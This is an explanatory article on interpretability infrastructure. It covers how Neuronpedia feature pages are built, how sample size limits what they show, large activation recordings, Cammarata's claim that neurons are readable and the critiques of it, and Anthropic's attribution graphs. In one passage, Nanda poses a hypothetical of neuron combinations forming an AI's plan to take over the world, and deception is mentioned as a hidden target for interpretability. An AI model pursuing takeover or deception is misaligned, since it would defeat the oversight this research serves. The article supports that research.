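Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data and code from OpenAI. It soon became a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, as Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*. Players wrote labels for neurons, and a language model scored the labels. Lin hoped to use the results to train models to label neurons accurately.

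Players submitted more than 10,000 labels, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The scores had the weaknesses that Huang and colleagues later measured, so a higher score doesn't prove that a label was accurate. The bigger difficulty was the number of features on the site, which had passed 60 million by March 2025, about 6,000 for every label the players had written.

Lin gives a different reason for closing the game in early 2024. He says it served only one narrow research question. With Joseph Bloom's guidance, he turned the site into a service that hosts other researchers' dictionaries, makes pages for them, and lets both people and programs run experiments. In March 2025 he released the code, so a research group can now run a private copy with its own model and data.

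### From a collection of texts to a page

SAEDashboard, an open-source program from Decode Research, produces most of what appears on a Neuronpedia feature page. Decode Research also runs Neuronpedia. According to its PyPI page, the program extends a tool that Callum McDougall wrote to reproduce Anthropic's dashboards. Neuronpedia's instructions for contributors, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, use the example of a dictionary of about 32,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

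The program loads this pretrained dictionary. The user then chooses a collection of texts, preferably the model's training data, and the program takes 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each from it. It runs the model on the passages in groups of 128, records the residual stream at layer 12, and uses the dictionary's encoder to calculate how active each feature is on each token.

Keeping every activation would be impractical, because 3,145,728 tokens and 32,768 features produce about 103 billion of them. At four bytes each, they would fill 412 gigabytes, even though nearly all are zero. SAEDashboard therefore processes the features in batches of 128, each of which needs about 1.6 gigabytes. For each feature, it selects example texts and computes the density, the histogram and the promoted tokens, after which it no longer needs the full list of activations. The whole job takes between half an hour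 and a few hours, depending on the hardware and the model.

A script then converts the output into Neuronpedia's format, and the files go into a database. A separate program, built on EleutherAI's labelling pipeline, can write and score the labels. To make the labels searchable, Neuronpedia uses an OpenAI model that turns text into a vector of 256 numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. A search for "cat" can then find features labelled "feline" or "tabby". For 50 million labels, these vectors would take only about 51 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

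The pages are also compact. In March 2025, Neuronpedia's public data came to just over 4 terabytes, with more than 3 billion activation records for its 60 million features. That averages roughly 50 records and 67 kilobytes per feature, so a page keeps a tiny selection from the millions of tokens the program processed.

### How the sample limits what a page can show

If a feature is active on a fraction p of all tokens and the sample has N tokens, then the page can draw on pN activations on average. If activations occur independently of each other, the chance that the sample contains none at all is

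(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

Sample size varies from page to page. Neuronpedia used 10,000 passages for a feature of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 32,768 for a feature of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A code example in *Analyze SAEs*, a guide from the OpenMOSS research group at Fudan University, processes 100 million tokens in passages of 1,024 tokens. The table applies the formula to a feature active on one token in a million.

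| Sample | Passages | Tokens in total | Expected activations | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B page | 10,000 | 1.28 million | 1.3 | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B page | 16,384 | 2.10 million | 2.1 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B example | 24,576 | 3.15 million | 3.1 | 4% |
| Pythia page | 32,768 | 4.19 million | 4.2 | 1.5% |
| OpenMOSS example | about 97,700 | 100 million | 100 | practically zero |

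Three or four examples aren't enough to judge a label, even when the chance of finding none is small. An autoencoder trained on 3 billion tokens would have had about 3,000 activations of the same feature to learn from, so it can learn a feature well even if that feature's page is almost empty.

The formula also underestimates the chance of finding no activations, because activations tend to come in groups. A feature for an unusual surgical procedure might be active five times in one article and then not again for millions of tokens. With groups of five, the Llama sample would contain an average of 0.26 relevant passages, and the chance of it containing none would rise to 77%.

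The length of the passages matters too. A feature that tracks whether a character in a story has lied can't be active in the right place if the lie was 500 tokens earlier and the passage starts after it. Neuronpedia gives a context of 1,024 tokens for one of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, eight times the length its instructions recommend for making pages. But 3.1 million tokens make 24,576 passages of 128 tokens or only 3,072 passages of 1,024, and fewer passages cover fewer subjects.

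The choice of texts can hide a feature in the same way. The Llama page uses conversations between people and chatbots, while the Pythia page uses a general collection of web pages, books and code. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, Neuronpedia offers examples from both chat and other text, which partly follows Bolukbasi and colleagues' recommendation to check several datasets.

### What Neuronpedia holds and what it computes live

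As of October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page lists 40 models and more than five terabytes of data. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent mixture-of-experts model. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons from 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models. Kimi K2 has over five times as many neurons as those 10 models combined.

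The number of features is less clear. The home page offers a search over 50 million features, but the site has pages for more than 64 million from the Gemma 3 models alone. If the 60 million from March 2025 are still there, the total is above 120 million, and the search figure is out of date or covers only some of the features.

Example texts, statistics and labels come from the database, so these parts of a page load without a model running. A model must be running when a visitor enters text to test one feature, asks which features are most active on a text, steers the model, or requests a new attribution graph (a diagram of the steps behind one answer). Each model needs its own server.

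According to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025), the site saves the results of live searches and steering so that people who open a shared link don't have to wait about ten seconds for the model to repeat the computation. It doesn't save the results of single-feature tests, because they need little computation.

These tests are probably the most useful live function for someone reading a page. A visitor who doubts the label "days of the week" can type a sentence about Thursday, then one about the Declaration of Independence. The tests also fill some of the gaps in the sample, but only when the visitor already has a guess about what the feature might respond to.

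### Gemma Scope 2 and Llama 3.3 70B

Most of Neuronpedia's recent growth comes from large collections of dictionaries that other organisations have trained. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) announced dictionaries for every size of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Its researchers stored about 110 petabytes of data to make the dictionaries, which have more than a trillion parameters in total.

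The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes two main kinds of dictionary, sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which cover all the layers and their parts. A transcoder uses a sparse set of features to predict the output of part of the network from its input. Its features therefore describe a step of the computation and not just the result, which helps researchers connect features into a circuit. The release also includes models that span several layers.

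A user must choose among several dictionaries for the same activations. For the 4-billion-parameter chat model, Google's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT* lists dictionaries with about 16,000 to a million features, and three settings for how many features are active per token, ranging from 10–20 to 60–150. For most purposes, it recommends the middle sizes, about 64,000 or 256,000, and the middle setting, 30–60. Because of feature splitting, the dictionary's size affects how narrow the feature on each page is.

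Making the pages took longer than releasing the dictionaries. In late January 2026, more than a month after the announcement, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that the weights were final but Neuronpedia was still uploading pages and labels for some models. They expected to finish in mid-February.

Coverage is much thinner for larger models. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, from November 2025, introduced Llama 3.3 70B as the site's biggest model yet, with a dictionary from Goodfire for layer 50 only. A live request could then include up to four prompts of 256 tokens, so reproducing the 1.28 million tokens behind one of the model's pages would have taken 1,250 full requests.

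On one of these Llama pages, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled feature 39,119 "clean and prepared processing". The feature's density of 0.038% corresponds to about 490 tokens in the sample. The ten tokens it suppresses most are all forms of "clean", such as "cleanliness" and "cleanup", while the tokens it promotes most, including "Bret" and "Roulette", have nothing obvious in common. Its direct effect is therefore to make cleaning words less likely, so a user who found it by searching labels and strengthened it to get more talk of cleaning might well get less.

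### interp-engine

Live functions are hard to provide for large models because the fastest software for running a model isn't designed to expose its activations. Research libraries give access to activations but run much more slowly. In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, which adds this access to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models quickly.

Lin (2026) says in *Introducing* that interp-engine offers 34 hook points, places in the computation where a researcher can read or overwrite activations. Their names are the same in every supported model, so code written for one architecture needs fewer changes to run on another. He reports more than 40 times the throughput of the standard Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but generation finished only about 7 times faster in a side-by-side demonstration on the same model. The larger figure may depend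 on serving many requests at once.

These are the developer's own measurements. Lin has published the benchmark results, along with scripts that compare interp-engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models. He says the comparisons uncovered wrong outputs in some of the other tools. These errors are easy to miss because a page built from slightly wrong activations looks just like a correct one.

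### Recording a trillion-parameter model

A feature page needs a few million tokens, but training a dictionary takes far more. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company recorded activations from Kimi K2 Thinking for this purpose. It ran 3 billion tokens of text through the model, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia, and saved the residual stream after one layer. The compressed files took up about 33 terabytes, so the storage per token was

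33 × 10¹² bytes / 3 × 10⁹ tokens = 11,000 bytes.

The vector for each token has 7,168 numbers, which would take 14,336 bytes at two bytes per number. If Goodfire used that precision, compression saved about 23%. Recording all 61 layers in the same way would fill about 2 petabytes. The 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, which covered every layer of several much smaller models, equal more than 3,000 single-layer recordings like Goodfire's.

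Each copy of the model occupied a node, a computer with eight GPUs, and processed 14,000 tokens per second while recording. With ten nodes, the running time was

3 × 10⁹ / (10 × 14,000) ≈ 21,400 seconds, or just under six hours.

The job would have taken two and a half days on a single node. Goodfire estimates that a simpler method would have taken close to a week on the same ten nodes. At 100 tokens per second, which Goodfire gives as the speed of a simple approach, the job would have taken 347 days.

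At 14,000 tokens per second, one node could process the 3.1 million tokens behind a typical set of feature pages in under four minutes. Calculating the features would take additional time, but for anyone with this kind of hardware, the small samples on current dashboards seem to be more a convention than a necessity.

Much of the speed comes from recording activations on texts that already exist. A model can process many tokens of a finished text at once, whereas it has to generate new text one token at a time. Goodfire therefore had any model answers written beforehand and recorded the activations as the model read them.

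The dictionary can be a bigger obstacle than the recording. A sparse autoencoder with 1,048,576 features for vectors of 7,168 numbers has

2 × 7,168 × 1,048,576 ≈ 15 billion weights,

because the encoder and the decoder each need one weight for every pair of feature and coordinate. One such dictionary for each of the 61 layers would have about 917 billion weights, nearly as many as Kimi K2 itself. chanind-goodfire, in *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, reports that GPU memory limits the size of a dictionary, and that less precise arithmetic made it possible to train one with 1,048,576 features on a single GPU. Those tests used single layers of two small models, with around 2 and 3 billion parameters. Kimi K2's vectors are wider, so the same number of features would need more memory.

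Goodfire trained an autoencoder on its recording of one layer and used the features to steer Kimi K2 Thinking while it reasoned about a coding task. This shows that the pipeline works from start to finish and that some of the features affect the model. It doesn't show how much of that layer the autoencoder captures, and the other 60 layers haven't been recorded yet.

### Finding the text behind an activation

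An example on a feature page is useful only if the page shades the right word. This is easy in a small experiment, because the program runs one text at a time, so the tenth vector belongs to the tenth token. Goodfire used SGLang, another open-source program for serving models, which is fast partly because it processes text in ways that break this correspondence.

SGLang joins tokens from many texts into one long list to keep the GPUs busy. Each token attends only to tokens in its own text, so the texts don't influence one another, but the vectors for all the texts come out in a single block. SGLang also cuts long texts into pieces and processes them in separate runs to limit memory use.

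Suppose a piece can have at most four tokens, and the program receives text A with six tokens and texts B and C with three each.

| Run | Rows in the output | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 4 | Text A, tokens 1 to 4 |
| 1 | 5 to 7 | Text B, tokens 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | Text A, tokens 5 to 6 |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | Text C, tokens 1 to 3 |

Row 2 of the second run is the second token of its piece. The earlier piece of text A had four tokens, so this row belongs to token 6 of the text. To compute this position, the program needs each piece's source text, its length, and the number of tokens that came before it.

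Splitting the model across eight GPUs also complicates recording, because each GPU holds part of the weights and computes only part of the result. Recording before the GPUs combine their results produces eight incomplete vectors for every token, and recording on every GPU afterwards produces eight identical copies. Goodfire records the residual stream just after the GPUs have combined the MLP's contribution with the rest, when a complete vector is available in one place.

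To avoid slowing the model down, the pipeline first copies each block of vectors to a reserved area of the same GPU's memory. It also queues a short note with the block's location and the details needed to identify its tokens. A second process reads the note, waits for the copy to finish, and moves the block to the computer's main memory. A third process then splits the block into separate texts, adds the length of any earlier pieces to get each token's true position, attaches an identifier for each text, and writes the compressed result to disk.

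A mistake in this last step could easily go unnoticed. The autoencoder's loss depends only on the vectors, so attaching the wrong text to every vector would not affect training. The error would appear on the feature pages, where, if all positions were off by one, a feature that responds to "bridge" would seem to respond to whatever word comes next. A language model might still write a plausible label for it.

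### Who can build these views

This pipeline requires access to a model's activations, and therefore to its weights. A company that offers a model only through a chat window or a paid programming interface normally returns text, which isn't enough to build a feature page. The models on Neuronpedia are therefore ones whose weights can be downloaded, such as Gemma, Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. Anthropic could make dashboards for Claude 3 Sonnet because it owns the model. Outsiders can inspect a closed model only if its developer runs the experiments for them or gives them access.

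Developers can also publish selected results. Neuronpedia displays attribution graphs from Anthropic's paper on its closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Readers can explore the examples Anthropic chose, but they can't request graphs for their own prompts, as they can with Gemma 2 2B.

Open weights don't give everyone the same access. Goodfire needed eight GPUs to hold one copy of Kimi K2 Thinking, which is beyond most university groups and nearly all individuals. Neuronpedia reduces this problem by running models for its visitors free of charge, and its *API and Exports* offers stored data for analysis elsewhere. Outsiders also usually lack the training data, because many developers release only the weights. They therefore can't follow the advice to build pages from the model's training data, and have to use a substitute such as the chatbot conversations on the Llama pages.

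## Goodfire's 2026 audit of individual neurons

Goodfire recorded about 33 terabytes of activations from Kimi K2 Thinking to train a dictionary for a single layer. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, has since argued that researchers may not need such dictionaries, because most of a network's own neurons are already readable. He made the argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published on 15 October 2026, which he labels a working hypothesis. Cammarata helped create the view he now rejects by co-writing the 2020 paper that made InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron famous and starting the OpenAI project that labelled GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023.

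### Poles and main jobs

Cammarata's figures for newer models count neuron poles, and a neuron has two of them. The reason lies in the type of MLP these models use, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe in the essay's technical companion. Each neuron takes two measurements of the token's vector x, called the gate and the up value, and multiplies them after applying a nonlinear function to the gate:

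a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If the gate is 3, an up value of 2 gives an activation a of about 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives about −5.7. If the gate is −3 and the up value is 2, the activation is only about −0.3. So the gate mostly controls whether the neuron is active, and the up value controls the sign. Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of one neuron as separate poles because opposite signs push the residual stream in opposite directions.

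One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes to the output "John" only when its activation is negative. A dashboard that listed only the texts with the highest activations would not show this.

Cammarata counts a pole as having one main job if a single idea accounts for most of what it does, even if it also responds a little to related ideas. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. The idea can be quite elaborate. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron for feeling righteous when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative.

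From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. These shares depend on the cutoff below which the auditor ignores activations, and on whether things such as closely related idioms in two languages count as one job. In the small sets he examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He says he kept a headline number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

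The tools can also make a neuron appear to have more unrelated functions than it does. Cammarata's tool used only the text before an activation as context, and it listed several unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron. Many of these were cases where the next word was "boat".

Cammarata says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and that the companion paper would give the details. However, that paper, published on 10 November, covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. The essay is therefore the main source for the claim about the largest models.

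### From 1.7% to 90%

Cammarata contrasts his new figures with those of the 2023 project, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He also re-examined 500 randomly sampled neurons from that model and now thinks about 70% of them have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

| Model and year of study | What was counted | Standard | Share that met it |
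|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | Score of GPT-4's label | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | about 90% |

The rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. The two figures describe the same network, GPT-2 XL, whose weights have not changed since 2019, so the rise cannot come from networks becoming cleaner. Sampling error for 500 neurons is about 4 percentage points either way, which is far too small to explain it.

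The 2023 and 2026 standards differ. In 2023, a neuron counted only if GPT-4 wrote a good label and then used it to predict the neuron's activations accurately, so a readable neuron could fail because GPT-4 did either job badly. In 2026, a neuron counted if it had one main meaning, even if nobody could predict its exact activation on each token. Scoring the new GPT-2 XL labels with the 2023 procedure would show how much of the improvement comes from the labels. Mowshowitz considers the work a solid contribution but warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison.

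The rise from 70% to 90% also involves a change of unit, from whole neurons to their positive and negative poles. A neuron that responds to surgery when positive and to Portuguese when negative would fail as a whole because it responds to two unrelated things, but each of its poles would pass. If the poles of each neuron passed or failed independently, a 90% pass rate would mean that both poles passed in only 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still respond to two different things. GPT-2 XL's neurons barely have a negative pole to count, because their activation function barely goes below zero.

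### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave neuron 55 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4e as an example of a polysemantic neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the original description, which lists cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Cammarata had seen the images for this neuron hundreds of times before he asked himself what one thing they might have in common, and he decided within seconds that it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car seen at an angle comes to a similar point. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. It does not respond to a snail's shell or to a dobermann's face, although a neuron for animal faces should respond to the dobermann. Cammarata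 says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each for a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

He has since qualified the claim. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a revision of 30 October, which clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is what they share. A pure V detector would respond as strongly to a folded paper plane as to a cat, and would ignore a cat whose outline contained no V. A neuron that favours cats and cars, linked by a V shape, is still a mixture, though not an arbitrary one. The V shape is also a less obvious fit for cat legs than for cat faces. Researchers could test which description fits better by showing the network plain V shapes and photographs of cats and cars from angles that hide the V.

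IBTimes UK quotes Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch.

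People can easily find a common theme in examples they have already seen. If a language-model neuron responded to the words "cat" and "car", someone could say it detects short words beginning with "ca", or things a household might own. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators usually found such themes even for random directions in BERT. A count of neurons with one main function should therefore be compared with the same count for random directions, and Tigges and colleagues include such baselines in their study of circuits. An explanation is also more convincing if it correctly predicts new examples. The pool table and the bullet train are better evidence for the V shape if somebody predicted them from it than if they were among the images that suggested it.

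Cammarata responds to the complaint about definitions by arguing that little in interpretability depends on where one draws the line around "one thing". He thinks the reason several things share a neuron matters much more. He also argues that observers often call a neuron polysemantic because they haven't found a good explanation for it yet.

One of his examples comes from a frontier language model, where a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to Bengali text and to web addresses containing base64. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses he found words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led him to "pr". Nobody would notice the "pr" in the addresses by reading the raw text, because base64 turns "product", for instance, into "cHJvZHVjdA==". The decoding makes this explanation harder to dismiss than a loose verbal theme, since base64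 follows a fixed rule, while translation gives an interpreter more freedom.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation. As training continues, a neuron extends its response to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the neuron after training might see fragments of words alongside a phrase about home improvement and conclude that the two were unrelated.

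The rival explanation is superposition. In Cammarata's account of that theory, a network that runs out of neurons groups unrelated things simply because they rarely interfere. Many groupings would work almost equally well, so the particular grouping would reveal almost nothing. If Cammarata's own explanation is right, the grouping shows what the network treats as similar.

Saved copies of a model from different stages of training are probably the best way to distinguish recursive generalisation from superposition. Under recursive generalisation, each new response should grow out of an earlier one, as "diy" did from "iy". Under superposition, a neuron could acquire an unrelated response without any intermediate step. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and reports that their responses spread to reasonably related things. Another test is to train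 the same network several times from different random starting weights. Arbitrary groupings should change from run to run, while groupings based on similarity should often recur. An observer willing to accept any link as "related" will see recursive generalisation everywhere, so the judges should not know which pairs come from real neurons.

Superposition suggests that a smaller network will combine more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained modified versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found coarser concepts in the small ones. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons.

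Those versions included architectural changes that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn. Cammarata says that, with the same model size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 experiments by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, who found no newer image network easier to interpret than the original InceptionV1, though they did not test Cammarata's networks. Running their prediction task on his retrained version would show whether other people find its neurons as clear as he does.

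A superposed feature is also useful only if later neurons can recover it. *Zoom In* described a car detector that seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons in the next layer, and interpreted this as the network storing "car" there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and he knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in toy models, but it remains uncertain how common it is in large networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some polysemantic neurons in that network's early layers into cleaner features. That result fits either theory, because an autoencoder could also separate the branches of a neuron that had generalised. But the autoencoders also found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set researchers had identified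 from single neurons. This suggests that a list of neurons can miss things the network represents, even if each neuron on it makes sense.

### Descriptions written by research agents

The companion paper relies less on human judgment about which activations belong together. Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive each strong activation and which later ones use it, then group activations with similar connections into "modes". A neuron that responds to two kinds of text has one mode if the network computes and uses both in the same way. Most neurons they studied had a single mode, or one far more important than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Any such grouping still requires choosing how similar two sets of connections must be.

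To justify concentrating on strong activations, Goodfire measured the effect of removing the weak ones. At each layer and token, it kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

The researchers then gave the neurons to research agents, which are language models that design and run experiments on their own. The agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways.

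1. A language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
2. The researchers switched the neuron off and then replaced its activations with ones predicted from the description. On passages where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
3. A language model used the description to write new text. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

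The 95% figure is the least informative, because tests against random text rarely expose a label that is too broad. The replacement test is much better because it requires a predicted activation at every token and measures whether the predictions are good enough for the rest of the model to use. The written texts confirm that a description captures what activates the neuron most, but not that it covers everything else the neuron responds to.

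### Readable neurons and the whole network

Even a correct description of every neuron might not let people predict what the model will do. In Hindustan Times, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Kimi K2's neurons form more than a quadrillion possible pairs, and a plan could involve far more than two neurons. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates, according to Newsroom America, that people can so far explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how millions of them produce an answer.

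Cammarata compares the problem to a jigsaw or a crossword, in which each piece of understanding limits what the neighbouring pieces can be. He also says that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, so he thinks mapping a whole network may be easier than looking only for something important but vague, such as deception. Checking neurons against their neighbours could plausibly catch bad labels. If most of the input to a supposed Colorado neuron came from neurons about storms, a researcher would know to look again. This is less convincing as an answer to Nanda, since researchers could label every neuron correctly and still miss the combination. Cammarata also suggests that studying neurons directly might be most of what interpretability needs, but he marks this as highly speculative.

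Larger models also use more neurons for each prediction. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons a model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest model has far more neurons, it still needed about twenty times as many per token. A reader may therefore find each neuron clearer in a larger model but have many more to read to understand one word of its output.

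Anthropic Fellows Shone and Dunlap found something similar with individual facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their work, done at a different company, supports part of Cammarata's view.

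The warmest reactions to the essay came from outside the field. One OpenAI employee predicted that people would remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers mostly called it fine. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Dean Ball, who praised the essay enthusiastically, cautioned in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about the neurons and wrong about what follows from them.

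### Neurons as the unit on a dashboard

Neurons have practical advantages for someone building a dashboard, even if parts of the theory are wrong. They are part of the network, so two research groups studying the same model find the same neurons, whereas two autoencoders trained on the same data can learn mostly different features. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, unlike the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet.

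A neuron page would need a different layout from OpenAI's 2023 viewer, and should show the two poles separately, with what each adds to the output. For example, an existing automatic description of the "John" neuron covers the texts that activate it but never mentions "John". A page that showed only those texts would make a password-cracking tool and a Gospel look unrelated, although the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases.

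MLP neurons are only part of a transformer. They do not show how attention moves information between tokens, and the residual stream has no neurons of its own. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will use different tools for different parts of the model, studying MLPs fairly directly, using a learned decomposition for the residual stream, and breaking attention down through its weights.

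## Anthropic's attribution graphs of single answers

An attribution graph is a diagram meant to show which features produced a particular answer. Labels alone would not show this, even if every neuron and feature had a correct one. Each graph covers one prompt and one output token, and it shows the active features, with arrows for their effects on each other and on the output. Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs and evaluates them mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time.

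### Replacing MLPs with transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. To connect a feature before an MLP with a feature after it, a researcher has to account for the MLP's nonlinear function, where the effect of one input depends on all the others. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP and using a few features to predict the MLP's output from its input.

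Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

E_ℓ holds the weights the features use to read, and each D holds the directions that one layer's features write to another layer. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the prediction error while penalising feature activity.

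Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. With a separate transcoder for each layer, each round of amplification adds a node to the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may be less accurate. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and if the real model does this too, the cross-layer graph doesn't show it.

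The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The research model's largest transcoder had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%. When the researchers replaced all of the research model's MLPs with this transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in only 50% of test cases. The test excluded tokens that the model predicted with more than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on ordinary text.

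### Error nodes and frozen attention

A substitute that changes the answer half the time can't explain the original very well, so the researchers build a local replacement model, which is valid for only one prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, find the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction at every layer and token, and add that difference back in as a fixed vector.

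Each of these differences appears on the graph as an error node. Arrows lead out of the node because the missing part of the MLP output affects later features, but none lead in because the transcoder doesn't explain what produced that part. The node also has no feature page to help a reader interpret it.

The researchers also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each token attends to each other token, and the divisors that rescale the residual stream. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds. The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but the error nodes guarantee this, so the match is not evidence that the features perform the same computation as the MLPs they replaced.

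### Computing and removing edges

The value of the edge, or arrow, from a source feature s to a later target feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much the target's input changes for each unit of that activation. The program computes the weight as

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d(s,ℓ) · J(ℓ) · e(t)

where d(s,ℓ) is the direction the source writes at layer ℓ and e(t) is the pattern the target reads. J(ℓ) is a matrix that combines every route from that layer to the target, whether it stays in the residual stream or moves to a later token through attention. Routes through another feature don't count, because they appear as separate edges.

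In an invented example, a "Texas" feature receives 2.0 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.6 from "state", −0.4 from a feature for another place, and 0.5 from an error node, for a total of 2.7. If this total is above the threshold, it is the feature's activation. The edges account for the entire activation, but 0.5 of it comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret.

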